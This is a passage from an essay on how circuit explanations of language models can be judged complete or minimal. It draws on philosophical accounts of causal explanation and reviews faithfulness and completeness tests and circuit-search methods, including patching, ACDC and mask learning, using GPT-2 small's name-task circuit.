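Krickel and colleagues present the four steps as an ideal and admit that actual research is much messier. Step 3, as stated, seems logically redundant, because a difference shared by all the higher-peaking mechanisms would appear in a comparison with any one of them, though it may still shorten the search. The demand in step 4 is a bigger problem. A signal can fail to pass because the two populations are out of sync, the axons have been cut, or a drug has blocked the cells' channels. These failures may have nothing in common except that something the signal needs is missing, which explains very little.

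A language model presents the same difficulty. GPT-2 small might prefer "John" because the two names have swapped roles, because an experimenter has damaged a head, or because an earlier sentence makes John the obvious recipient. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing the original run with one closely matched run, as in the name-swapping experiments described earlier. This is step 3 without step 4, so some of the differences they find may be specific to that pair of sentences. Repeating the comparison over many pairs and keeping the differences that recur comes closer to what the method requires.

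### How far down an explanation has to go

Each relevant part has parts of its own. An attention head consists of matrices, a matrix consists of parameters, and a computer stores each parameter in physical memory cells. Changing any of these can change the output. If they all count as relevant, a Salmon-complete explanation seems to extend down to the electrons in the memory cells, and the complaint about endless details applies again, this time to smaller and smaller parts.

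Kohár and Krickel argue that an explanation should stop at the crucial points of intervention, where an intervention produces the intended phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues acknowledge that the least effort may well depend on practical matters, such as which experimental tools are available. A complete explanation could then become incomplete when a new tool, such as a better electrode, becomes available. The criterion is also hard to apply to a neural network, because a program can overwrite a single parameter about as easily as the whole output of an attention head. "Effort" would have to mean something else, such as how many numbers the researcher has to change.

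Woodward adds a proportionality requirement to his interventionist account of causes: a good explanation cites a cause that is just enough for its effect. The following example is adapted from *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014). Suppose any car that takes a certain bend at more than 30 mph crashes, and any slower car stays on the road. A car takes the bend at 50 mph and crashes. "It was going at 50 mph" is too specific, because the car would also have crashed at 40 or 60. "It was going at more than 20 mph" is too weak, because the car would have been safe at 25. "It was going at more than 30 mph" is proportional, because it covers all the speeds at which the car would have crashed and no others.

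Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality, taken literally, does not favour this last explanation. Interventionists let a cause be any variable with at least two possible values, so we could choose one whose only values are "50 mph" and "20 mph". The crash happens at 50 mph but not at 20 mph, so neither value is redundant, and the variable seems to fit its effect as exactly as "more than 30 mph or not" does. Proportionality seemed to favour the last explanation only because we were implicitly comparing 50 mph with all the other possible speeds.

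We could make that comparison explicit by requiring the values of the cause to cover every possibility. This would rule out the variable with two exact speeds, which has no value for a car going at 40 mph. But Franklin-Hall argues that the requirement leads to explanations so general that they are almost empty. Cars can also crash on that bend because of ice, a burst tyre or a sleeping driver. A variable with the values "at least one condition sufficient for a crash is present" and "no such condition is present" covers all the possibilities and matches the effect perfectly, but nobody investigating the accident would accept it as an explanation.

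She also considers adding a preference for stable relationships, those that still hold when the background circumstances change, but argues that this does not pick out the explanations scientists actually give either. The catch-all variable is hard to exclude this way, since it already allows for every circumstance in which a car would crash. She concludes that interventionists need to restrict which variables are acceptable. She regards this as a problem for every causal theory of explanation, and Strevens's cohesion requirement, discussed earlier, is one attempt to solve it.

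In response to such criticisms, Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulated proportionality and introduced the idea of conditional irrelevance. In the car example, the exact speed is irrelevant to the crash, conditional on whether the speed exceeds 30 mph, because:

- changing whether the speed exceeds 30 mph changes whether the car crashes;
- changing the exact speed, say from 50 to 20 mph, can also change whether it crashes;
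- once we fix the speed as above 30 mph, no further change consistent with that makes any difference to whether it crashes.

So an explanation that mentions only the threshold loses nothing by omitting the exact speed. This holds only for what is being explained here. If we wanted to explain how badly the car was damaged, the difference between 40 and 60 mph would matter.

Researchers can test for conditional irrelevance in a network. The hypothetical head described earlier contributed 7 when the right answer was the first name and 3 when it was the second, but a more realistic head might contribute between 6.5 and 7.5 in the first case and between 2.5 and 3.5 in the second. A researcher could swap the head's activations between sentences where the right answer is the first name. If the model never changes which name it ranks higher, the exact value is irrelevant to the ranking, conditional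 on whether the contribution is in the high or the low range, though it probably still affects the exact logit difference.

Conditional irrelevance justifies leaving out detail below a chosen level, which is a large part of what a circuit explanation needs, but it doesn't determine which level to choose. We could explain a car crash by saying only that some condition sufficient for a crash was present. Given that fact, the car's speed, the ice and the burst tyre are all conditionally irrelevant, so this empty explanation passes the test as well as a useful one does.

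Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes a similar complaint about the mechanists. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters (signalling chemicals) at one end when its other end is exposed to them. The textbook explanation describes receptors, channels that open, ions that flow in, and finally the release of the chemicals. She describes three rival models that also connect the input to the output:

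- One replaces a step in the causal chain with a harmless vibration of the cell membrane that always accompanies it.
- Another divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- A third describes the motion of every atom.

All three models describe the neuron truthfully, but none is a good explanation. Mechanists say a model should cite causes, divide a system into its proper parts and describe it at the right level. Franklin-Hall argues that their accounts of these standards do not yet exclude the bad models.

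The four chunks leave out no part of the neuron. One could similarly divide the 12 layers of GPT-2 small into four blocks of three and draw an arrow from each block to the next. The diagram would include everything, and the blocks would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly because together they are the model, but they would not explain why it prefers "Mary" to "John". Making an explanation more complete therefore helps little unless the researcher has already chosen informative parts.

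### How anyone could show that an explanation is complete

In 2015, Tudor Baetu also asked how mechanists could show that an explanation includes all the relevant parts, as they say it should. Searching for more parts and finding none is weak evidence, because the search may have been poor. A plausible account of how each step leads to the next is not much stronger evidence. For example, suppose a protein shuts off the gene that produces it. Depending on the rates and delays involved, the protein's level may settle down or rise and fall indefinitely, and a verbal account of the mechanism fits both outcomes.

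Baetu proposes building a quantitative model. Researchers measure the properties of the known parts, write equations for how the parts interact, and run a simulation to see whether it generates the phenomenon. If it does, parts with those properties, organised in that way, are sufficient for the phenomenon. If it does not, the explanation omits something or describes something wrongly.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of a squid's giant nerve fibre shows what such a test can achieve. Their equations described the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the fibre's membrane. They fitted the equations to experiments in which they held the voltage across the membrane at chosen values, then used them to calculate how an action potential would behave when the voltage was free to change. The calculated action potential had nearly the right shape and travelled at 18.8 metres per second,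 compared with 21.2 in the real fibre.

Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what let ions through the cell membrane. Krickel and colleagues quote Craver's remark that "channel" was then a filler term for something that later research would identify. A model can therefore generate a phenomenon accurately while an important part of the mechanism is still unspecified. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that equations of a very different form might have described their measurements equally well.

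A simulation can also succeed when the model contains idle parts, or when it lacks a relevant part whose effect the researchers have unknowingly absorbed into a fitted parameter. Success shows that the described parts could produce the phenomenon, but in the real system a different pathway may produce it while the described one contributes nothing. Baetu's test is therefore much better at exposing a gap in an explanation than at proving that none remains.

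With a neural network, researchers can skip the simulation and run the circuit itself, with baseline values in place of everything else. This removes the danger of mismeasuring the parts, but it also removes a check on how they are described. Baetu's simulation is built from the scientists' description of each part, so it can fail if the description is wrong. A circuit test usually runs the network's own heads, which behave the same however they are described. Suppose a researcher believes a head copies the first name, but it really copies whichever name has occurred only once. Her mistake would not affect whether the circuit passes. To test her description, she would have to replace the head with a simple program that copies the first name and see whether the behaviour survives.

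### What a circuit diagram could be

Hochstein argues in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that disputes over how much an explanation must include arise partly because philosophers conflate questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms, and explanations. The word "complete" can apply to at least these three things.

A complete mechanism exists in the network whether or not anyone has found it. The complete mechanism for the preference for "Mary" over "John" consists of every component and connection relevant to that contrast, together with what each one does. A diagram cannot be a mechanism, although the circuit it depicts could be one.

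A complete description would state all of those facts and no irrelevant ones. A printout of GPT-2 small's parameters would fail because it would contain the relevant facts without separating them from the rest. A diagram of boxes and arrows usually leaves out relevant facts. It shows which heads influence which others, but a box labelled only with a head's layer and number is a filler term, as "channel" was in 1952. Adding a few words about what the head does helps, but a complete description must also include any details of its operation that affect the ranking of the two names. A diagram could sometimes include these details, especially if conditional irrelevance lets the researcher reduce each head's activity to a few coarse states.

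The diagram of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentences is probably incomplete, because it leaves out MLPs that the model needs for the task. The omission leaves a gap in the explanation only if any of those MLPs helps determine which name scores higher, rather than just providing conditions that favour both names equally.

Most circuit diagrams are best understood as complete enough for a particular purpose, which has to be stated. Someone who wants to know whether a model relies on the order of the names may need only a diagram of a few heads and a rough account of what they carry. The same diagram can be badly incomplete for someone who wants to predict what will happen after one of those heads is removed, because they also need to know about any backup that would take over, even if it does nothing on an ordinary run.

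## Sufficient, necessary, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging their circuit for the Mary and John sentences: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers kept these names but often used them for different measurements. A circuit can pass one of these measurements and fail another, so it matters which one a paper reports.

In all of these definitions, M is the whole model, C is a circuit in it, and F is the average score on the task, such as the mean logit difference. F(C) is the score after ablating everything outside C. M ∖ K is the model after ablating a set of components K, and C ∖ K is the circuit after ablating K as well. The empty circuit, ∅, is what remains after ablating every component under test.

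### What each test measures

A circuit is sufficient if it scores about as well as the model, which means that this gap is small:

gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

Most papers call this faithfulness. Because F is an average, a circuit can score too high on some sentences and too low on others and still have a small gap.

The size of the gap depends on the units of F, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, rescale the score:

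normalised score = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The normalised score is 1 if the circuit scores the same as the model and 0 if it scores the same as the empty circuit. For example, if the model scores 3, the circuit 2.5 and the empty circuit 0.5, the normalised score is (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5), or 0.8.

A normalised score above 1 is also a mismatch. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads scored 0.89 on one version of a task, while the intact model scored 0.55. Such a circuit can do the task, but it may lack components that lower the model's score. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two common ways to summarise the normalised scores of circuits of many sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of scores, so it rises when a circuit outperforms the model. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and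 1, so it counts the excess as an error.

The complement test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the network intact. If the circuit is necessary, F(M ∖ C) falls to about F(∅). Arora and colleagues rescale this score in the same way, so its ideal value is 0. A sufficient circuit is not always necessary, because other components may compensate for its loss. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore reports the effect of removing a circuit separately from the circuit's performance on its own.

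A circuit can also be sufficient for one behaviour and necessary for another. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, they found one containing 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters. On its own, it produced predictions that correlated closely with real two-word statistics (r = 0.959), so it is sufficient for crude predictions. Full models also need such sets for their much better predictions. When Chang and Bergen ablated them, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token, whereas ablating a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

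Completeness under knockouts is more demanding. It requires the following score to be small for every subset K of the circuit:

incompleteness = |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

If we ablate the same components K in the circuit and the model, the two should still perform alike. When K is empty, this is the sufficiency test. When K is the whole circuit, it is the complement test, which compares the empty circuit with the model without the circuit. Chang and Bergen therefore say that completeness implies both sufficiency and necessity, although necessity follows only if the behaviour disappears when everything is ablated.

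The whole model passes all three tests trivially, so Wang and colleagues also require minimality. For each component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components in the circuit for which this score is large:

minimality score = |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

It is therefore enough for a component to make a difference after the researcher has removed some of the others, even if it makes none in the intact circuit.

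### Two pathways to one output

A small example, adapted from one in Wang and colleagues' paper, shows how these tests can give different results. The input X is 0 or 1 equally often. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if either component is 1. F is the share of cases in which Y equals X. The intact network scores 1, and a network whose output does not depend on X scores 0.5.

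Suppose we ablate a component by setting it to 0, and someone proposes the circuit {A}. With B at 0, the output is still a copy of X, so the circuit scores 1 and is sufficient. If we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty, always outputs 0 and scores 0.5, while the model still has B and scores 1. {A} is therefore incomplete, with an incompleteness of 0.5. The behaviour is overdetermined because either pathway alone is enough to produce it.

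The circuit {A, B} is the whole network, so it is complete. It is also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense, because once B has been removed, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

These conclusions depend on the baseline and on how the two pathways combine. The table shows the same test with ablation to 1, and with Y = A AND B, which is 1 only if both components are 1.

| Output | Value after ablation | Score of {A} alone | Score of the network without A | Verdict on {A} |
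|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Sufficient but not necessary |
| A OR B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| A AND B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | Sufficient but not necessary |

{A} is incomplete in every row. It fails after we remove A in the rows where it is sufficient, and before we remove anything in the rows where it is not.

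The baseline matters because setting a component to 0 changes nothing when X is already 0, so this ablation tests only how the network produces a 1. Setting a component to 1 tests only how the network produces a 0. The OR network outputs 1 if either component is active and 0 only if both are inactive, so it is redundant only in how it produces a 1. If we instead replace a component's value with the one it takes on another random input, the test covers both outputs. {A} and the network without A then each score 0.75 with either gate, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

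Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply this logic to real networks. They describe circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, in which each input contributes separately to a sum. Their gates concern whether a component keeps its original activation, not whether its value is 0 or 1, so the AND network with ablation to 1 would count as an OR gate. They work out the smallest circuit that passes each test:

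- A sufficient circuit needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate.
- A circuit that passes the complement test needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate, because losing one input is enough to disable an AND gate.

A circuit that passes both tests can still be missing components when one gate feeds another, a case that Chen and colleagues exclude by assuming that each gate feeds the output directly. Suppose that A, B and D all copy X, that Y = A OR (B AND D), and that ablation sets components to 0. The circuit {A, B} scores 1 because A is enough, and the rest of the network, D, scores 0.5, so {A, B} is both sufficient and necessary. Yet if we remove A, the circuit scores 0.5 while the model still scores 1 by using B and D together. Only knocking out part of the circuit reveals that D is missing. B does fail the minimality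 test, because it makes no difference in a circuit without D, but that result would lead us to drop B when we should add D.

Overdetermination also puts completeness in conflict with stricter definitions of minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail. In the first OR network with ablation to 0, {A, B} is not locally minimal, because it still works if only A or only B is removed. The circuits {A} and {B} are locally minimal but incomplete. Both are sufficient, which is a simple case of what *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness. A locally minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary. If one component adds 1 to the score and another subtracts 1, removing either changes the score but removing both does not. Cardinal minimality, the strictest notion in *Formal Mechanistic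 Interpretability*, therefore requires that no valid circuit be smaller.

### The tests applied to GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small finds the right name by identifying the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. They divided the attention heads responsible into seven classes.

| Class | Number of heads | Proposed role in the example |
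|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record which token came just before the current one |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal where the first one is |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by a different route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
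| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers are knocked out |

These add up to 26 heads, which matches the list in the paper, although Wang and colleagues mention 28 in their ICLR 2023 abstract.

The circuit's mean logit difference is within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the model's performance. A table in the paper's appendix appears to list the same circuit's score as 2.62, which would still be 74%.

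The 26 heads are sufficient only when the MLPs are present. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads in these tests and left every MLP intact. The model fails if they knock out all the MLPs after the first layer (the logit difference drops to −1.1), but knocking out any one of these had little effect. This could be another case of overdetermination, in which the later MLPs can compensate for one another's removal, or the damage may simply accumulate. Chang and Bergen's definition of sufficiency makes such support explicit by requiring a circuit to produce the behaviour when added to some minimal subnetwork, ideally one whose behaviour we already understand. Here that subnetwork includes all the MLPs, whose effect Wang and colleagues list among the things they do not understand.

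Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail without them, because these heads have large direct effects on the logit difference. They then used path patching, which isolates the effect of chosen connections, to find which heads affected the output directly after the knockout. From the heads that did not already belong to another class, they selected eight backup heads whose effect was above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

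This discovery led Wang and colleagues to the completeness criterion. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they couldn't test every possible knockout. When they knocked out random subsets and whole classes of heads, the circuit still performed similarly to the model. They then searched for damaging subsets by adding one head at a time and found incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion. One of the damaging sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because these sets mixed heads from different classes, they could not tell what the circuit was missing.

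They also tested a naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads, two of the induction heads and one of the duplicate token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, but its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, so anyone judging by sufficiency alone would choose it over the full circuit. Knocking out heads at random or a whole class at a time showed that it was incomplete, because the damaged model did much better than the damaged naive circuit. Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. The full circuit is therefore better under random and whole-class knockouts, but it has not been shown to be better under the worst knockouts.

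All 26 heads pass the minimality test, although some barely do. For two of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues had to remove the name movers and the negative heads first. Removing either backup head then lowered the circuit's logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the model's original score. The negative heads pass because removing both raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, which is higher than the intact model's. A component can therefore pass whether it helps or hinders, as long as it makes some difference.

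Chen and colleagues later looked for logic gates in the same model and task. For OR gates, removing one input had little effect on the output. For AND gates, removing one input did about as much damage as removing two, while for ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. They also compared the inputs with Wang and colleagues' classes of heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that heads in the same class can replace one another but the steps of the algorithm cannot.

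Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that Wang and colleagues' evaluation was too lenient. They object that a few very large logit differences can distort an average, so they count how often a circuit picks the right name. They also use zero ablation, because they think mean activations and activations from similar sentences still carry information about the original input. Under these conditions, a circuit found by the automated search method ACDC picked the right name only 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. Their own method found a circuit that used 3% of the model's edges, included every MLP and always picked the right name.

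Yu and colleagues treat the ACDC circuit as equivalent to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the two differ. The ACDC circuit's failure may also be partly due to the side effects of zero ablation. Still, the result is a real case of two tests ranking circuits in opposite orders. The ACDC circuit did much worse on its own than Yu and colleagues' edge-based circuit, but removing it did slightly more damage. The model was right 50.6% of the time without the ACDC circuit and 57.5% of the time without the edge-based circuit.

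### Different meanings of "completeness"

Yu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues all call the complement test "completeness". Yu and colleagues do so because nobody can test every subset of a large circuit and because they consider a random sample of subsets unreliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) agrees that completeness under knockouts is computationally intractable, but regards it as the closest proxy for whether a circuit and a model carry out the same algorithm. The complement test is a substitute that takes little computation, but it examines only one of the many possible knockouts.

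Completeness means different things in different papers. Arora and colleagues report it as the normalised score of the complement, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, and lower is better. They also use the word for an unrelated property of their method for scoring components, namely that the total score stays the same from one layer to the next. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a "second sense" of completeness, which is whether the selected heads still perform their function on prompts not used to select them. This tests generalisation, and a circuit could pass the test while missing an entire duplicate pathway.

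Other terms vary too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the distance between the circuit's and the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and "sufficiency" for the circuit's accuracy on the task. A circuit can be sufficient but not faithful in these senses, because it may always rank "Mary" above "John" while giving other words quite different probabilities from the model's. Yu and colleagues reject the full-vocabulary measure because a circuit for one task should not have to reproduce the model's other behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also uses "minimality" for the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps. This fraction measures the circuit's size but not whether every part matters, since a circuit with few edges can still contain idle ones.

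### Which standard of explanation each test applies

The sufficiency test applies the standard shared by Strevens and Baetu, that the cited factors must be enough to produce the outcome. The complement test checks whether the outcome would have occurred without them. A circuit that fails the complement test may still be responsible for the behaviour alongside a duplicate, like either of the two cannonballs that broke the jar.

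Minimality resembles Mackie's rule that a cause is an indispensable part of some set of conditions sufficient for the effect. In the OR network with ablation to 0, A qualifies because {A} is sufficient and the empty circuit is not. Wang and colleagues' version is looser because it requires only that removing a component changes the circuit's score, even if the circuit was not sufficient. For example, the two backup heads moved the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 in a circuit that had already lost most of its ability.

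Together, completeness under knockouts and minimality come closest to Craver and Kaplan's demand for all and only the relevant factors, but do not quite meet it, because completeness tests only the combined effect of the components a circuit leaves out. Suppose two components outside the circuit always cancel, one adding 1 to the logit difference and the other subtracting 1. If their contributions simply add to those of the other components, the circuit and the model will agree after every knockout within the circuit, so the circuit counts as complete. Yet ablating either omitted component alone would change the model's output.

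### Whether an idle backup is relevant

A backup component that does nothing in normal running raises a harder question about relevance. Suppose we change the OR network so that B copies X only when A is silent:

B = X AND (NOT A)

In the intact network, B is now always 0. If we ablate A to 0, B starts copying X and the output is still correct. With this baseline, every score is the same as before: 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone, 1 for both and 0.5 for neither. So none of the four tests can distinguish a duplicate that is always active from a backup that activates only after damage.

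We can distinguish a duplicate from an idle backup by freezing B, as in the earlier three-neuron example. If we hold B at its original values while ablating A, the score stays at 1 if B is a duplicate and falls to 0.5 if B is an idle backup.

Accounts of relevance differ on whether such a backup counts as relevant. Chang and Bergen count a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour under any ablation of the model, which includes idle backups. Strevens would exclude them from an explanation of a normal run, because he requires the explanation to follow the actual causal process, and no process leads from the idle component to the output. The verbal definition in Wang and colleagues' paper does not require a complete circuit to include an idle backup, since such a circuit "contains all the nodes used to perform the task" and the intact model does not use the backup, but the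 paper's formula penalises a circuit for omitting one.

An idle backup helps explain why a behaviour is reliable, but not why it occurred on an ordinary run. Completeness under knockouts covers every damaged version of the model as well as the intact one, so it tests a larger explanation than most circuit researchers set out to give. A high incompleteness score can therefore mean either that the circuit omits something the model uses, or that it omits only something the model would use if damaged.

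According to Wang and colleagues, the backup heads that took over in GPT-2 small were already making small positive contributions before the knockout. Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers even then, which makes them weak duplicates more than idle backups. Two others attended to both names equally and copied both, so they would have done little to favour either. Part of the recovery came from the negative heads, which opposed the right name less strongly after the knockout. One of them began to support it.

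## How researchers choose components and paths

Whether an idle backup ends up in a circuit depends on how researchers choose components. They decide which units to consider, which of those units they may remove, which input to contrast with the original, how to score an effect, how to search, and how large an effect must be to count. Some of these decisions exclude components before any experiment begins.

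### Units and candidates

In their 2024 survey, Mueller and colleagues compare the units researchers use. A model has few layers, so even a slow method can test all of them, but each layer does so many things that finding an important one explains little. Neurons are much finer units that researchers can still test one at a time, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Groups of neurons might carry more information, but n neurons form 2ⁿ groups, which is too many to test. Attention heads are few, but most also have several roles.

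Researchers can instead look for features in the form of directions in activation space. Each direction is a weighted combination of neurons and ideally stands for one recognisable property. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers first train an extra component to pick out a finite list, and this training can introduce its own errors. Some information also does not fit a single direction, such as the days of the week, which language models can represent as points on a circle.

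The choice of units limits which influences a circuit search can separate. Suppose a head helps choose between two names through one later head and does something unrelated through another. A search over heads must keep or drop both influences together, but a search over edges can keep either one alone. Researchers can search over edges because the residual stream is a sum, so a head in layer 9 in effect receives a separate input from every earlier component. Yu and colleagues divide the model further. They treat the parts of a head that determine where it attends and what it copies as separate nodes, and their search can remove individual parameters as well as edges.

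Researchers also restrict which units are candidates for removal. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues reasoned that the Mary and John task only requires moving information between positions, which is what attention does. They therefore searched over heads alone and treated the MLPs as part of the connections between heads, so their search could not have shown that an MLP was relevant. When Chen and colleagues later searched the same model with MLPs as candidates, the result included many MLPs. However, their search scored changes across the whole vocabulary, so it could have included an MLP for its effect on other words, even if that MLP did not help to choose between the names.

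### The contrasting input and the score

A search can find a component only if ablation changes its value. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a short program, so the correct circuit was supposedly known in advance. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries the position numbers that the model needs for this calculation. The edge seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys those numbers, but unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces them with identical numbers from another input.

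The earlier researchers had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, then searched with resampling and concluded that three automatic methods had failed to recover the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit as the edges that resampling requires, and adapted all three methods to work on edges. Every method then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent failure came from using one baseline to define the correct circuit and another to search for it.

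The score also affects which components a search finds. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some look for components that improve performance on the task, and others look for any component with a strong effect, including a harmful one. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the correct name's logit, belong in the circuit only under the second goal. Ranking components by signed effect will drop these heads, while ranking by absolute effect will keep them.

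### Patching one component at a time

The simplest search is activation patching. Researchers call the run on the original sentence the clean run and the run on an altered sentence the corrupted run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store every activation.
2. Repeat the clean run, but give one component its activation from the corrupted run.
3. Let all later components respond, and record how much the score changes.
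4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other component, then rank the components by their effects.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so the search takes 156 patched runs for each pair of sentences. The method treats a component as relevant if changing it alone changes the score. This is close to Woodward's test when all other components can change in response, so it has the same difficulty with duplicates and backups.

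Researchers can also search in the other direction, by restoring one clean activation in the corrupted run. The two directions can give opposite results. The following examples, adapted from a toy model by Chen and colleagues, use a node that receives inputs from A and B. Each input is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and s is their sum.

| Gate | Output | Both inputs clean | One clean, one corrupted | Both inputs corrupted |
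|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, s − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | min(s, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | s | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both directions produce the state in the middle column, but corrupting one input of a clean run compares it with the column to its left, while restoring one input of a corrupted run compares it with the column to its right. Corrupting either input of the AND gate alone lowers its output from 1 to 0, so we find both A and B. Doing the same to the OR gate changes nothing, so we find neither. When we instead restore either input alone, the OR gate's output rises from 0 to 1, but the AND gate's output stays at 0. We find both inputs of an ADDER gate in either direction.

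Most circuit searches corrupt a clean run, so they are good at finding steps that all have to happen and poor at finding alternatives.

### Following a path

Activation patching shows that a head matters but not which later components it acts through, so researchers use path patching to isolate a route. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head H influences head K. She runs the clean sentence but gives K H's output from the corrupted run, while every other component still receives H's clean output. Any change in the model's answer then has to come through K.

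Wang and colleagues applied this method to one connection at a time. Such a search usually works backwards, first finding the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. A component therefore counts as relevant only for its effect along a specified route. A head that acts weakly through many routes may fall below the cut-off on each, even if its total effect is large. The search also cannot separate the contributions of components that the researcher treats as part of the route, as Wang and colleagues did with the MLPs.

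Patching a single edge changes every path that uses it. To isolate one path, the researcher has to track what passes from each node to the next along that path.

### Removing edges greedily

ACDC automates the backward search. It scores a circuit by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which it applies to the model's and the circuit's predictions. Chen and colleagues set out the algorithm as follows:

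1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Visit the nodes in reverse order, starting from the output.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted run.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC treats an edge as relevant if the circuit needs it, given the edges that remain when it is tested. This is almost exactly Strevens's procedure of deleting statements from an explanation, and the result depends on the order of deletion in the same way. Suppose an OR gate has inputs A and B, and ACDC tests the edge from A first. Corrupting that edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes it. The edge from B is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested the edge from B first, it would have kept the edge from A instead.

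The threshold τ applies to one removal at a time, so small increases in divergence can add up. If each of a thousand removals raises the divergence by slightly less than τ, the final circuit's divergence from the model can be almost 1,000τ.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Both ACDC and patching need at least one run of the model for every component or edge that they test, which is expensive for large models. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from a fixed, small number of runs. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each activation changes slightly:

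estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

For an edge that carries a vector, the multiplication is a dot product. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly between the two values, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. In the table above, suppose a single component supplies the OR gate with 2, and its corrupted value is 0. Corrupting it lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the output is flat around s = 2, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated effect is 0, even though the component is the only cause of the output.

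A variant based on integrated gradients averages the gradient at points between the clean and corrupted values. In this example, the gradient is 0 from s = 2 to s = 1 and 1 from s = 1 to s = 0, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in s, −2, gives the correct effect, −1.

Attribution treats a component as relevant if the output is sensitive to it while all the others keep their values. Averaging the gradient corrects errors from curvature but does not reveal duplicates. If A and B each supply 1 to the OR gate, corrupting either one alone has no effect, so an accurate estimate is 0 for both. ACDC at least keeps one of them, because it tests each removal with the earlier removals still in place. Mueller and colleagues also note that gradient methods are not strictly causal, since they estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out.

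### Learning a mask

The remaining approach searches for the whole circuit at once. It attaches a switch, called a mask, to each edge or parameter and trains the switches while leaving the model's own parameters fixed. In Yu and colleagues' version, each switch has an adjustable number. The program adds random noise to this number, converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and turns the switch on if the value exceeds 0.5. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce three penalties:

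- The circuit gets a penalty when it assigns a low probability to the model's own answer.
- The rest of the network gets a penalty when its answers are far from evenly spread over the options.
- Every switch that stays on adds a penalty for size.

Under this method, a component is relevant if it belongs to a small set of components that perform well together. This can reveal combinations that tests of single components would miss, but the size penalty favours dropping duplicates. The second penalty counteracts this, because the rest of the network still does the task if a duplicate remains in it.

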